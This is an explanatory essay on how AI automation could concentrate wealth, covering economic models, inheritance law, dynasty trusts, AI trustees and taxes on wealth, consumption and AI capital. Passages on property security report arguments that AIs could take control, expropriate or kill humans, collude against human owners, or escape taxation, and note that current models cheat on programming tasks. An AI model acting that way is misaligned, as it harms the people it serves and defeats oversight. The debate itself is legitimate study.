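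Bayraktar compares long-run outcomes under two sets of assumptions. In the adverse case, automation displaces many low-skilled workers, makes it harder to move up and wears out old equipment faster, and its profits go to few owners. Household consumption and the capital stock then end up lower than they would have been without automation. In the favorable case, productivity rises more, less equipment becomes obsolete and ownership is broader, and both rise. Based on current figures for AI adoption, investment, pay and share ownership, Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two cases.

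These are scenarios more than estimates. Bayraktar chose the strength of several effects and describes the adverse case as a stress test. The settings are severe enough that, at half of full automation, low-skilled workers sell about a fifth as much work as before and capital wears out at 18.5% a year instead of 6%. But even at full automation, low-skilled workers would still sell some work, and high-skilled workers would sell 42% more than at the start.

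Ownership enters through a simple formula:

household return = return on capital + θ × (profits from automation / capital)

Here θ is the fraction of those profits that domestic households receive. If the profits are worth 4% of the capital stock and households receive half of them, every household's rate of return rises by two percentage points. The increase is the same for someone with $1,000 and someone with $1 billion, and people without savings gain nothing from broader ownership in this sense.

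If wages were zero in this model, the distribution of capital would stay fixed, because the model has no bequests, lasting differences in returns, or losses of whole fortunes to make families' wealth diverge.

### Could owners finance automation by themselves?

People can buy stakes in companies partly because companies want their savings. If automation cuts workers' pay, it also cuts the savings that help pay for more automation. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when owners can finance the remaining automation alone, a point they call breakaway.

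The paper's most surprising result is that a shift of income toward owners of machines and AI can keep automation going even when its latest step lowers output. Suppose an economy produces 100, needs to invest 25 to continue automating, and splits its income equally between workers, who save 10%, and owners, who save 40%. Owners save 20 and workers save 5, so the investment requires both. If automation raises the owners' share of income to 70%, they save 28, which is enough without the workers' savings. Even if output fell to 95, owners would save 26.6.

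As Edhan and Hellman explain, Sachs and Kotlikoff showed in 2012 that, before that point, displaced workers might save so little that the economy later accumulates less capital.

In the model of Edhan and Hellman, human and artificial labor replace each other fairly easily. Adding artificial labor always increases owners' savings, but whether it lowers total pay depends on how closely it substitutes for human labor. Total pay can shrink even while average pay per job holds steady or rises, because fewer jobs remain. That would leave a few well-paid workers who could still save and many people who couldn't, so fewer people could become owners even before labor income disappeared.

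The investor in the model may also stop relying on workers' savings while they are still useful, because adjusting is costly and workers' income will decline. If real companies behaved this way, ordinary people might have fewer chances to invest in the automated economy well before their wages ran out. This is an inference from the model, which divides income between workers and owners and doesn't track family wealth.

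Bond and Kremens (2023) address ownership more directly. Edhan and Hellman describe their work as studying how unequal financial barriers affect distribution as automation approaches 100% without reaching it. These barriers matter more as wages shrink. Suppose two families each reinvest 60% of their returns, but one can buy into companies that earn 10% and the other can only use a bank account that pays 2%. Without wages, the ratio of their wealth doubles about every 14 years.

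### Which models test the end of wages

None of the five models that track the wealth of separate households simulates an economy without labor income, not even the one with "post-automation" in its title. This is partly because the models solve for a long-run state in which the distribution of wealth is stable, and without wages such a state might not exist. The results would then depend on how ownership was distributed when wages ended and on how many years the simulation ran.

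| Model | Capital and labor | Families and inheritance | Time span | Concentration | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaymak and colleagues | Neither complements nor substitutes | Bequests, often from people with similar skills and returns; no marriage | Long-run state | Top 1% own 35% of wealth, or 20% without extreme pay | Remain |
| Moll and colleagues | Neither; machines take over tasks | Random loss of a whole fortune stands in for inheritance | Path from 1980 and long-run state | Income tail measure rises from 0.54 to 0.65 | Remain |
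| Rockall and colleagues | Machines take over tasks; AI helps some workers in one version | Adapted from the random-loss model | Before and after an AI wave | Wealth Gini rises 7.18 points | Remain |
| *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* | Gross complements | Newcomers with little wealth replace the dead | Runs until the distribution settles | Top 1% own 24% of wealth; foreign ownership rises | Remain |
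| Bayraktar | Neither; machines take over tasks | None; households never die | Long-run states | Main results are for total consumption and capital, not top shares | Remain |
| Edhan and Hellman | Human and artificial labor are substitutes | None; workers and owners only | Path toward full automation | Not modeled | May shrink or persist |

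## Inheritance law, trusts and the security of property

The simulations replace inheritance law with something simpler, such as a small yearly chance that a family loses everything. Actual inheritance law determines whether an estate goes to one child or several, whether the heirs may sell it, and how long a dead owner's instructions bind them. These rules would matter more without wages, because heirs could not earn back what they lost.

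### Rules that keep estates whole

Primogeniture, which traditionally favored the eldest son, keeps an estate undivided, but the heir can still gamble it away. Entail (in English law, the "fee tail") guards against this by letting the holder live off the estate but not sell it or leave it to anyone except the next heir.

Equal division among children breaks estates up, and forced heirship makes some division compulsory. French law reserves half of an estate for an only child, two-thirds for two children and three-quarters for three or more. A parent with €12 million and three children must leave them €3 million each and may give the other €3 million to anyone, so a favorite child can get at most half of the estate.

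Forced heirship lowers wealth concentration but can make family fortunes last longer, because it also keeps money in the family. An American founder with three children can leave 80% of a fortune to charity, whereas French law would allow only 25%.

One old argument for primogeniture was that dividing a farm made it less productive. Heirs can divide company shares without harming the company, though a family that splits a controlling stake may lose control.

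### What happened after abolition

Trammell and Patel note that most Western countries abolished fee tails one to two centuries ago. Several American states did so around the time of the Revolution, to prevent a hereditary aristocracy.

Denmark took much longer. According to Danske Herregaarde's *Count's Estates, Baronies and Entailed Estates*, ancient Danish law divided land among all the children, with a sister getting half as much as a brother. Under the absolute monarchy, noble families could keep an estate whole by entailing it, and by 1849 the country had about 80 counts' estates and baronies. Its first constitution, adopted that year, banned new ones, but most of the existing ones lasted another 70 years, until Denmark abolished entailed estates in 1919.

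Land records from Dudelange, a rural municipality in Luxembourg, show that in 1766 two feudal lords held 44% of its land wealth, which included the dues their tenants owed them. France annexed Luxembourg in 1795 and canceled the dues. By 1842 the largest owner had about as much land as the lords had owned directly, but only 12% of the wealth. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.84 to 0.70.

Among the families who stayed, however, the ranking by landholding changed much less. Landowners in 1872 still tended to rank higher if their ancestors had ranked high in 1842 and, to a lesser extent, in 1766. Families went on passing down land much as before, and those with more children divided it into smaller pieces. So abolishing feudalism reduced concentration by canceling a type of claim, while inheritance kept the same families ahead. These figures cover land in a single municipality, and the fall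 in the Gini disappears if the calculation leaves out outside owners and tenants whose dues exceeded the value of their land.

### The rule against perpetuities

For centuries, English and American law limited how long owners could control property after their deaths, mainly through the rule against perpetuities. The rule covers gifts to people who will qualify for them only in the future. Ownership of such a gift must become certain no later than 21 years after the death of someone who was alive when the donor made it.

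Suppose a woman sets up a trust for her descendants in 2026, when her youngest grandchild is one year old. If that grandchild dies in 2110, any remaining questions about who owns the trust's assets must be settled by 2131. The owners can then end the trust and take the money, and the founder cannot prevent this. The limit was based on the idea that people may provide for relatives they know and for the childhood of the next generation, but cannot foresee what later descendants will need.

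*Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (Sitkoff and Schanzenbach 2005) explains why American states began to drop the rule against perpetuities. Before 1986, a rich parent could leave money in a trust that paid income to a daughter for life and then to a granddaughter for life. Neither woman's death triggered estate tax on the trust, because the property was not theirs to pass on. In 1986 Congress began taxing transfers that skip a generation, but it exempted the first $1 million from each donor. The exemption is $15 million in 2026.

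Congress set no time limit on the exemption from the generation-skipping transfer tax and left the length of trusts to state law. In a state that doesn't limit how long a trust can last, the exempt money and everything it earns can escape estate tax forever. If $15 million grows at 5% a year after inflation and the trust pays nothing out, it becomes $1.2 billion after 90 years. With a 40% tax every 30 years, it would be about $260 million.

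### How a dynasty trust works

A dynasty trust is built to use this exemption. The founder transfers assets to a trustee, often a bank, which manages them for the founder's descendants. The trust document sets how much each beneficiary may receive and when. A daughter might get the income for life and the right to choose which of the founder's descendants benefit after her. Because she can't give the assets to herself, tax law doesn't treat them as hers.

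A trust prevents any one generation from spending the capital. It also keeps any shares it holds under common control, so a trust with 50 beneficiaries can vote like a single owner. Each descendant's portion can still shrink as the family grows.

A $15 million exemption can be valuable even to a founder with $100 billion who uses it early. Estate planners recommend using it for assets that are likely to rise a lot. If $15 million of shares in a young AI company grew a thousandfold, they would be worth $15 billion, all of it exempt.

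### Where the trust money went

Only three states had dropped the rule against perpetuities before the 1986 generation-skipping transfer tax, according to Sitkoff's *Perpetuities, Taxes, and Asset Protection*. Twenty had done so by the end of 2004, and nearly half eventually did. To test whether this attracted trust assets, Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used the reports that banks and trust companies file with federal regulators. They compared the change in trust assets in states that dropped the rule with the change in other states over the same years.

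Abolishing the rule against perpetuities, which limits how long a trust can last, raised a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or 20%, and the average account by about $200,000. Across the 17 states in the data, this implies that roughly $100 billion had moved by 2003, about a tenth of all reported trust assets. The money went only to states that did not tax the income of out-of-state trusts. Those states gained no direct tax revenue, so Sitkoff and Schanzenbach suggest that local banks and lawyers lobbied for the change.

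Much more money may be involved now. Nonprofit Quarterly reports estimates of $1.1 trillion in trust assets in Illinois and $669 billion in New Hampshire, though these figures include all kinds of trusts. It lists South Dakota, Alaska, Nevada and Delaware as the states with the most permissive trust laws.

This is good evidence that rich families respond to trust law, but it doesn't show that perpetual trusts keep families rich for longer. Most of these trusts are less than 40 years old, and the old rule would have let them last about a century anyway.

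### Foundations and the 5% rule

A charitable foundation has no heirs to divide it and can last indefinitely. It grows when its returns and new gifts exceed its grants and costs. US law generally requires a private foundation to pay out about 5% of its assets each year.

A foundation that pays out exactly 5% and earns 5% stays the same size. Whether its share of all capital grows depends on how much other owners reinvest. Suppose they reinvest 60% of their returns and live on the rest:

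| Return | Foundation's growth | Economy's growth | Foundation's share of all capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 3% | Halves every 23 years |
| 10% | 5% | 6% | Halves every 73 years |
| 50% | 45% | 30% | Doubles about every 6 years |

The foundation starts to outgrow the economy when its return exceeds 12.5%. At a 50% return, it would have to pay out 20% of its assets a year to keep its share constant.

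Trammell and Patel expect foundations to hold a growing share of wealth after automation, and note that foundations can already get around much of the 5% minimum annual payout. But whether foundations' share grows depends on how much other owners spend. If everyone else consumed 4% of their wealth each year, whatever it earned, the share held by a foundation paying out 5% would slowly shrink, even at a 50% return. The rule would then still limit foundations, while families and their trusts, which face no such minimum, could spend less and grow faster.

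### Could AI trustees stop heirs from overspending?

Trammell and Patel argue that spendthrift heirs have always been an important limit on dynasties, and would be the only one once wages no longer help other families catch up. Parents would then have more reason to restrict what their children can do with inherited wealth. Trusts already help them do this, and AI could help further because an AI agent may be much easier to hold to a policy than a person.

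Bad luck, taxes and marriage reduce fortunes, as does overspending by heirs. The risk of overspending compounds over generations, so reducing it can preserve many more fortunes. If each generation has a one in five chance of spending the whole fortune, 11% of fortunes survive ten generations. If trusts cut that risk to one in twenty, 60% survive.

Of the ways trusts fail today, bad management is the easiest for an AI trustee to fix. A trustee who charges 1% of assets a year leaves a fortune 63% smaller after a century than it would have been without the fee, even if the investments do well. An AI could charge much less, and it wouldn't retire or give in to a persuasive heir.

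In a divorce, a court can often reach money that a trust has already paid to a beneficiary, but not money that the trustee is allowed to refuse to pay. An AI trustee could refuse more reliably than a relative in the same role, but the protection comes mainly from the law, which could change.

Litigation and amendment are the hardest problems for a trust with an AI trustee. Beneficiaries can sue over how a trustee treats them, courts can remove a trustee, and many states let courts or the parties change terms that no longer make sense. A court could still remove an AI trustee that had never agreed to a change. The heirs would have AI lawyers too, and without other income they would have more reason to sue. An AI also can't keep a trust going if a legislature restores the rule against perpetuities and applies it to existing trusts.

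History also gives some reason to doubt that many people want to control distant descendants. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, found that states that dropped the rule against perpetuities before the 1986 generation-skipping transfer tax gained no extra trust business. They conclude that the tax, rather than a desire for control, caused the rise of perpetual trusts. But the donors they studied had descendants who could work, and donors whose descendants would have nothing else to live on might care more about control.

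### Will anyone honor the claims?

All of this assumes that courts, companies and governments will keep treating today's ownership records as binding. Zvi doubts that people would remain the main owners of capital or that their property would be secure at any scale. He thinks discussions of inherited wealth after automation also tacitly assume that people will survive, that they will invest sensibly even though AI systems think far better than they do, and that a working government will be able to collect any taxes meant to limit inequality.

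Zvi considers this combination very unlikely. If voters kept real control, he expects they would redistribute extreme fortunes. If they didn't, the outcome would depend on whoever had taken control, by default the AIs. He quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares legal title in such a world to writing a claim on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea.

Scott Alexander argues in an Astral Codex Ten essay that AI could prevent a permanent class of rich heirs by killing everyone, or, if it is well aligned, by leveling out wealth on its own judgment. The essay is titled after the saying that it is easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. He doubts that AIs will level out wealth, because companies and governments would both rather have AIs that obey them. He finds it "pretty likely" that governments would step in and tax the largest fortunes.

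*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that property rights rest on power, so they won't survive the arrival of a much more powerful AI. In a comment, Alexander argues that they could. AI companies train their models to follow a published document whose instructions include obeying the law. If that training works, and nobody has time to replace it before AIs become far more capable than people, the old economic order could continue because the AIs help people run it. An executive who secretly changed the document to seize power would need the cooperation of many colleagues.

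Other commenters reply that current models cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed the document. One adds that a whole company could turn its AI against the rest of the world even if its chief executive couldn't do so alone. A small group in control might still divide everything by formal rules, but it would have little reason to follow today's shareholdings and would more naturally give each conspirator an equal share.

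### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that human property claims could survive even among AIs that care nothing for people. His example is Alaska, whose private and state wealth comes to about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, defeat Alaska and take it all. They don't, he argues, mainly because nobody's property would then feel safe and investment would collapse. AIs that owned property would have the same reason not to rob humans, since each would fear being next. He makes the same case in a 2026 AXRP podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*.

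Assadi recommends giving AIs property rights so that they have something to lose. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* also proposes basic private-law rights for AIs, but Assadi points out that its argument assumes AIs will want to buy human labor. His own argument doesn't, so it is more relevant to a world without labor income.

The historical evidence on the security of property is mixed. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, seized crops and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, although a civil war was also under way, and Lenin soon retreated from these policies. The British in India left some princely families their lands until 1948, but in Tasmania settlers killed or deported a people who had been isolated for about 12,000 years and had no authorities to negotiate with.

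Assadi infers that expropriation is most likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a much weaker one, and less likely if AIs join the human economy gradually. He accepts that his argument fails if a single AI outgrows everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules. Around the start of 2026, he put the chance of a runaway acceleration in AI software at 5–10%.

A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* cites the biologist John Maynard Smith's work on animal territory, which shows how a rule of ownership can last. Suppose two animals meet over a nest worth 10 points. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the nest or suffering an injury that loses it 20 points, so a fight is worth −5 on average. If both follow the rule "whoever was there first keeps it", each averages 5 points, because each is first half the time. Among animals that follow the rule,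 one that always fights gets the nest unopposed when it arrives first but has to fight when it doesn't. It averages only 2.5 points, so breaking the rule doesn't spread.

If the other animal is too weak to cause injury, the aggressor wins every time and averages 10, so the rule protects the weak only if other strong animals punish the aggressor or stop trusting it. AIs could avoid that punishment and distrust by respecting one another's property but not humans'. Zvi thinks AIs might do this, as people have often done to rich groups that had little power. Assadi replies that conflicts rarely follow a line like the one between humans and AIs, and that denying AIs rights would make it more obvious.

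### Ownership passing to AIs

Letting AIs own property might keep human property secure while shrinking its share of total wealth. Suppose AIs own 1% of all capital and reinvest 95% of their returns, while people own the rest and reinvest 60%. If both earn 50% a year, AIs would own half of all capital after about 36 years. At a 10% return, it would take about 140 years. People would keep getting richer, and inequality among them could remain unchanged.

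AIs could also gain ownership by being better informed. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, another LessWrong post, compares humans to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet within 100 to 200 years they were minor players in most industrial countries. Capital took new forms, such as factories and railways, and most of the growth went to new firms that the old owners didn't know how to find. Investors can't easily avoid this by diversifying, because no fund holds every start-up. Founders and workers also kept some of the gains, since investors couldn't tell in advance how much each project was worth.

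Commenters dispute the comparison with European aristocrats. One points out that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average, and others reply that this counts only the families that kept their titles and wealth. English probate records suggest that both sides are partly right, since families can lose their dominance and still be much richer than average for generations. Another commenter argues that the comparison fails if AIs are reliably loyal to their owners, because it would then be as if the aristocrats had owned a share of all the industrialists and workers, and that share had been devoted to making them richer.

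### Ownership passing to states

A state could also take over the capital. Trammell and Patel think redistribution should become easier after automation, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage work. They suggest that ordinary people could lose their economic power but keep political power, because the ability to cause destruction is also a source of power. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes this, and Zvi sides with him. Kulveit expects human capacity for useful violence to fall to zero along with the human share of capital.

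A state that owned everything wouldn't necessarily have to plan the economy centrally. Trammell and Patel describe AI entrepreneurs competing while the state holds all the shares and pays citizens cash. Families would then have no fortunes to pass on, and trusts and inheritance rules would matter little. Trammell and Patel's main reason for keeping private property instead is that spreading out ownership also spreads out power.

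## Taxes on wealth, inheritance and consumption

If property stays private and courts keep enforcing today's claims, taxes are the main way a government can limit how concentrated ownership becomes. The rates it needs depend on how much faster the largest fortunes grow than the others.

### The tax that stops a fortune from pulling away

Without wages, a yearly tax of *t* on a rich family's wealth slows the growth of the ratio between its fortune and a poor family's to

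*s*_R *r*_R − *s*_P *r*_P − *t*

if the family pays with money it would otherwise have reinvested. The ratio stops growing when *t* equals the rich family's growth advantage. If the rich family again saves 80% of its income and the poor one 60%, the tax has to be 2% when both earn a 10% return and 10% when both earn 50%.

Each of these taxes takes a fifth of the rich family's income, so a 20% tax on its returns would work at either rate of return. By contrast, a legislature that had chosen a 2% wealth tax would have to keep raising it. But the tax on returns would have to cover gains on shares the family hasn't sold, which most countries leave untaxed.

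The necessary rate is lower if people outside the top group invest the revenue. When the top group owns a fraction *S* of all wealth and everyone else invests all the revenue, the rate is (1 − *S*) times the top group's growth advantage. For an American top 1% with 32.5% of wealth and a 2-point advantage, that is about 1.4% a year. If people spend what they receive, the rate is the full 2%. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) explains that the form of payment also matters, because cash and shares give citizens different degrees of control over capital.

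A government could also tax fortunes only at death, or only once:

| Rich family's growth advantage | Yearly wealth tax that cancels it | Estate tax with the same effect, one death every 30 years | The same, one death every 60 years | How long a one-time 5% wealth tax sets the family back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1% | 26% | 45% | 5 years |
| 2 points | 2% | 45% | 70% | 2.6 years |
| 10 points | 10% | 95% | 99.8% | 6 months |

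A one-time tax can raise a lot of money, but it barely affects concentration in the long run. Estate taxes can match a yearly tax when growth advantages are small, but at high growth rates they would have to take nearly the whole estate.

### Taxing what people spend

Economists who study taxation mostly prefer to tax consumption. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) calculate how much governments could raise from taxing pay as its share of income falls. If a 1% fall in take-home pay makes people work 0.5% less, a labor tax can raise at most half of national income when capital's share is a third, 18% when it is 80%, and 5% when it is 95%. They recommend consumption taxes as the main source of revenue when labor has lost its importance but people still consume most of what the economy produces.

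A constant consumption tax does not discourage saving. A 100% tax doubles the price of everything, so a dollar buys half as much this year, next year and in fifty years, and nobody gains by spending early. The tax works like a one-time levy of 50% on existing fortunes. A tax on returns, by contrast, reduces the reward for saving. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government that taxes returns could therefore replace that tax with a higher consumption tax and make some people better off without making anyone worse off.

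With equal payments to everyone, a consumption tax can make living standards almost equal. Suppose one family owns $4 million and another $100,000. Each takes 4% of its fortune a year to live on, and also spends everything it receives from the government, which divides the tax revenue equally between them:

| Consumption tax | Rich family's consumption | Poor family's consumption | Ratio of their fortunes |
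|---|---|---|---|
| None | $160,000 | $4,000 | 40 |
| 100% | $121,000 | $43,000 | 40 |
| 900% | $89,800 | $74,200 | 40 |

At a 900% tax rate, the rich family consumes only 21% more than the poor one. But it still owns forty times as much, because both fortunes keep growing at the same rate. If the rich family withdrew only 2% of its wealth a year, the ratio of their fortunes would double about every 35 years at any tax rate in the table.

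Korinek and Lockwood assume that everyone is equally patient, so differences in patience never widen the gaps between families. Trammell and Patel drop that assumption. In a note added to their essay in January 2026, they accept that a flat consumption tax causes no inefficiency in a capital-only economy, but they conclude that ownership still eventually becomes completely concentrated. When large investors earn higher returns, the payments slow this concentration but don't stop it. Poorer families would do better if they invested part of each payment, but people who expect the payments to keep growing have little reason to.

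The economist Tom Holden, as summarized by Zvi, thinks that only inequality in consumption matters, and on that view a consumption tax is close to ideal. Zvi mostly agrees about consumption among humans, but thinks people are often right to fear large fortunes because money becomes power. The 900% tax would leave the rich family with forty shareholder votes for every one the poor family had.

The claim that consumption taxes don't distort saving also holds only under certain conditions. TaxProf Blog's *Galle* summarizes a 2026 essay in which law professor Brian Galle argues that such taxes are unlikely to be a satisfactory response to inequality. One way to meet the conditions is for people to get no enjoyment from wealth itself. If they do enjoy it, or the influence it brings, a consumption tax leaves that benefit untaxed. Someone with $100 billion who spends $50 million a year, tax included,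 would pay $25 million under a 100% consumption tax, or 0.025% of the fortune.

Very high consumption taxes would also be hard to collect. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5%. At rates well above that, people would buy on the black market or do more for themselves at home, such as washing dishes by hand to avoid the tax on a dishwasher. If consumption taxes can go no higher, Korinek and Lockwood would add a tax on capital income, because a small one reduces inequality immediately and discourages little saving.

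They also sort proposals for taxing AI by this logic. A tax on consumers' purchases of tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models produce) is a consumption tax, while a tax on data center chips is a capital tax. During the first stage, they would exempt businesses that use AI to produce other things.

### Taxing capital and estates

A tax whose rate rises with the size of the fortune is the most direct way to stop concentration, and Trammell and Patel, following Piketty, consider it essentially the only way to keep pre-tax incomes and wealth from becoming extremely unequal. Their condition is that the future tax bill must be a larger percentage of wealth for richer people. A progressive consumption tax could meet this condition in principle, but if the rich expected a later government to cut the top rates, they would delay spending and keep owning the machines in the meantime.

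A wealth tax slows growth if the recipients spend the money, because a capital-only economy grows only through reinvestment. If the richest families own half of all capital, a 2% annual tax on their wealth, paid out to people who spend it, lowers growth by one percentage point. After 35 years, the economy is about 30% smaller than it would have been, before counting any saving that the tax discourages. If the recipients reinvested the money instead, the transfer itself would not slow growth, which is an argument for payments that people can't easily spend.

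Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones, perhaps starting with a grant to every baby. They expect taxing inheritances to reduce saving less than taxing living owners does, since people seem to care less about their heirs' money than about their own. They cite an estimate that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer. Someone who saves $2 million in case they live to 100, but dies at 80, would have saved most of it regardless of the estate tax.

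This argument is weaker for the largest fortunes, because nobody keeps $50 billion as insurance against a long life. Zvi raises two other objections. Very rich people may stop dying once AI has advanced medicine far enough, and an estate tax high enough to matter would give families a very strong incentive to avoid it. The table above supports the second objection, since at a 10-point growth advantage the rate must be 95% even if someone dies every 30 years. Sweden's repeal of a tax with a top rate of 30% had almost no immediate effect on inequality among heirs, but that is little evidence about the effect of rates as high as 95%.

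### Land taxes and spending rules

Land is attractive to tax because landlords can't move it abroad or produce less of it. But a land tax can't raise more than land earns, since nobody would want to own an acre that rents for $100 a year and is taxed $120. Natural resources earn around 5% of world income, while American governments now collect about 25% of national output in taxes. City land earns more because people want to live near one another, but Trammell and Patel expect that advantage to shrink if capital can easily move elsewhere.

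Korinek and Lockwood extend the idea to anything that earns more than was needed to bring it into use, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits, rare earth deposits, unique datasets and monopoly profits. In principle, a government could tax these excess returns at close to 100% without discouraging investment, but they are hard to identify. Suppose ten AI companies each invest $10 billion, nine fail, and the tenth is worth $100 billion. The tenth company's $90 billion gain looks like a windfall, but the investors as a group only broke even. They would not have invested if they had expected a 100% tax on that gain.

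Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich individuals to spend a minimum fraction of their money, as American law already requires of foundations. If the state confiscates whatever they fail to spend, the rule is a 100% tax on saving above a limit. Suppose a family earns $10 million a year and reinvests $8 million. If the law requires it to spend at least $4 million, it must consume another $2 million or lose it, so it can reinvest at most $6 million. If everyone complies, the minimum raises no revenue, but it slows growth as much as a tax whose recipients spend the money.

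The rule also needs a definition of spending. Zvi expects a lot of deliberate waste, and Trammell and Patel concede that owners might choose spending that resembles investment, such as research. For people with small fortunes, they consider the opposite rule, a maximum on spending, so that families don't use up the assets they and their heirs will have to live on.

### When AI systems own the capital

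Consumption taxes fail if people consume little of the economy's output. In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, this happens either because AI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes, or because a few owners with nothing left to buy reinvest nearly everything. Governments then have to tax the capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

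In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which is how much less they value a benefit for each year they wait for it. Economists commonly put that at about 4% a year. Suppose AI systems have capital of 100, which grows to 120 in a year after their own spending. A 4% tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow. A 20% tax gives people 24 but leaves only 96, so the revenue shrinks every year. From the tenth year on, the 4% tax raises more each year than the 20% tax, and the gap keeps widening.

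The 4% rate depends on how much people are assumed to value extra consumption when they are already rich. If an extra dollar loses value faster as incomes rise, people who expect to be much richer later should take more now. Under one standard set of parameter values, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11% when AI capital grows 20% a year before tax. Their formula gives 20% when it grows 50% a year.

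The calculated tax gives people the most satisfaction over time. Stopping AIs from outgrowing human owners would require a tax equal to the AIs' growth advantage, which could be much higher.

Corporate income taxes could be a starting point for a harvesting tax, since they already apply to legal entities that aren't people. But they let companies deduct interest and the falling value of their equipment, which largely exempts the ordinary return on capital. A harvesting tax would have to include that return.

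Commenting on an earlier version of the paper in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) asks why AIs that had escaped human control would let people tax them, and doubts that taxation would mean much in such a world. If people stay in charge, Weinzierl is less worried about taxing capital than Korinek and Lockwood are. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and profits despite economists' advice, perhaps because voters accept an economic system more readily when its winners pay. Losing some investment would also matter less in a very rich economy.

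### Would capital taxes hurt workers first?

Before wages disappear, a tax on capital may lower them. Albrecht argues that savers won't accept an after-tax return below the rate that compensates them for waiting. If that rate is 4% and the government takes a fifth of all returns, machines must earn 5% before tax. Companies then keep fewer machines per worker until the return rises to 5%, so each worker produces and earns less. International cooperation doesn't solve this, because people can also avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

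The effect can be very large. Suppose capital and labor are neither complements nor substitutes overall, as in the simulations of American automation, and ignore depreciation. If capital earns a third of income, the 20% tax eventually lowers wages by 11%. Giving workers all the revenue adds 10% to their reduced wages, which leaves them about 2% worse off than without the tax. If capital earns 80% of income, wages fall by 59%, and workers are 26% worse off even with all the revenue. Albrecht adds that the losses grow when machines replace workers easily, the same condition that makes inequality rise.

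Zvi replies that redistribution obviously can reduce inequality, and that the economy would be so rich that a tiny tax could support everyone. This is right for tiny taxes. With the same 80% capital share, a 2% tax on returns leaves workers only 0.4% worse off after they receive the revenue. But the reply doesn't address Albrecht's point about large taxes, if savers really respond that strongly.

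But the calculation describes the long run, after owners have let machines wear out without replacing them. Until then, much of the tax falls on owners, and people without jobs gain from the payments without losing any wages. The objection also weakens once wages are negligible, because in a capital-only economy the return on capital does not rise when there is less of it, so owners can't pass the tax on. Albrecht's remaining objection is then that the tax slows growth. High capital taxes are therefore more dangerous to workers during the transition than after it.

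Taxing AI can be worthwhile even during the transition. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) models traditional capital and AI separately and finds that a tax on AI becomes worthwhile when office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs, which could happen soon. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that a tax on AI can reduce inequality in the short run by more than a general tax on capital, because AI is more unevenly distributed than other capital in its model. It also finds that taxing capital reduces inequality less if the revenue subsidizes work than if it funds a basic income for everyone, and increases inequality if the revenue subsidizes AI.

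### How fast capital can leave

People care much more about where they live than about where their machines are. When one country raises its tax on capital, investors don't have to ship anything abroad. They can simply build their next factory somewhere else. Suppose investors own equal amounts of capital in two countries and reinvest all their returns. One country raises its tax, and from then on they invest only in the other. The second country has twice as much capital as the first after

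0.41 / (*r* + *δ*) years

where *r* is the return after depreciation and *δ* is the rate at which machines lose value. (The 0.41 is the natural logarithm of 1.5, because the total only has to grow by half when nothing wears out.) With no depreciation this takes about 8 years at a 5% return and 5 months at 100%. If machines lose 30% of their value a year, as Trammell and Patel report for AI chips, it takes only 14 months even at a 5% return.

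Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make capital more mobile in other ways too. Factories would no longer need skilled workers nearby, and companies might put machines in international waters or in space, outside any country's tax laws.

A government can avoid much of this by taxing its residents on everything they own worldwide. The tax then doesn't depend on where the machines are, but the government needs other countries to report who owns what. In 2010 the United States passed a law imposing a 30% tax on payments to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, which led Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy.

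Trammell and Patel doubt that such threats would keep working. Tax havens are weak today because most have few people, and a country's economy can't grow far beyond what its workers can run. Without that limit, a haven that attracted enough investment could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. If a haven with 1% of the world's capital grew at 50% a year while the rest of the world grew at 40%, it would have as much capital as everyone else combined in 46 years. They hope AI will make international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but call that hope tenuous.

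### What happened when Europe taxed wealth

In 1990 twelve European countries taxed their residents' net wealth every year, according to the OECD. By 2018 only Norway, Spain and Switzerland still did. Top rates were rarely above 2.5%, so nobody has tried a yearly tax close to the 10% that very fast growth might require. Many countries also exempted the assets most relevant to this question. France, for example, did not count managers' stakes in their own companies, so a similar law would miss much of today's AI founders' wealth.

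Two of the studies that *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites measure how people respond to taxes. Swiss cantons (states) set their own wealth tax rates. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes*, by Marius Brülhart and colleagues, found that when a canton cut its rate by one percentage point, the wealth its residents reported rose by at least 43% within six years. About a quarter of this came from people moving and a fifth from higher house prices. Extra saving explained little of the rest, which was probably mostly wealth that people had hidden. Swiss banks don't report their customers' accounts to the tax office, so a government with direct access to share registers would probably lose much less taxable wealth.

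The other study, *Taxing Top Wealth*, uses records from Sweden and Denmark to examine whether the rich leave the country. It found that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point lowers the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2% in the long run.

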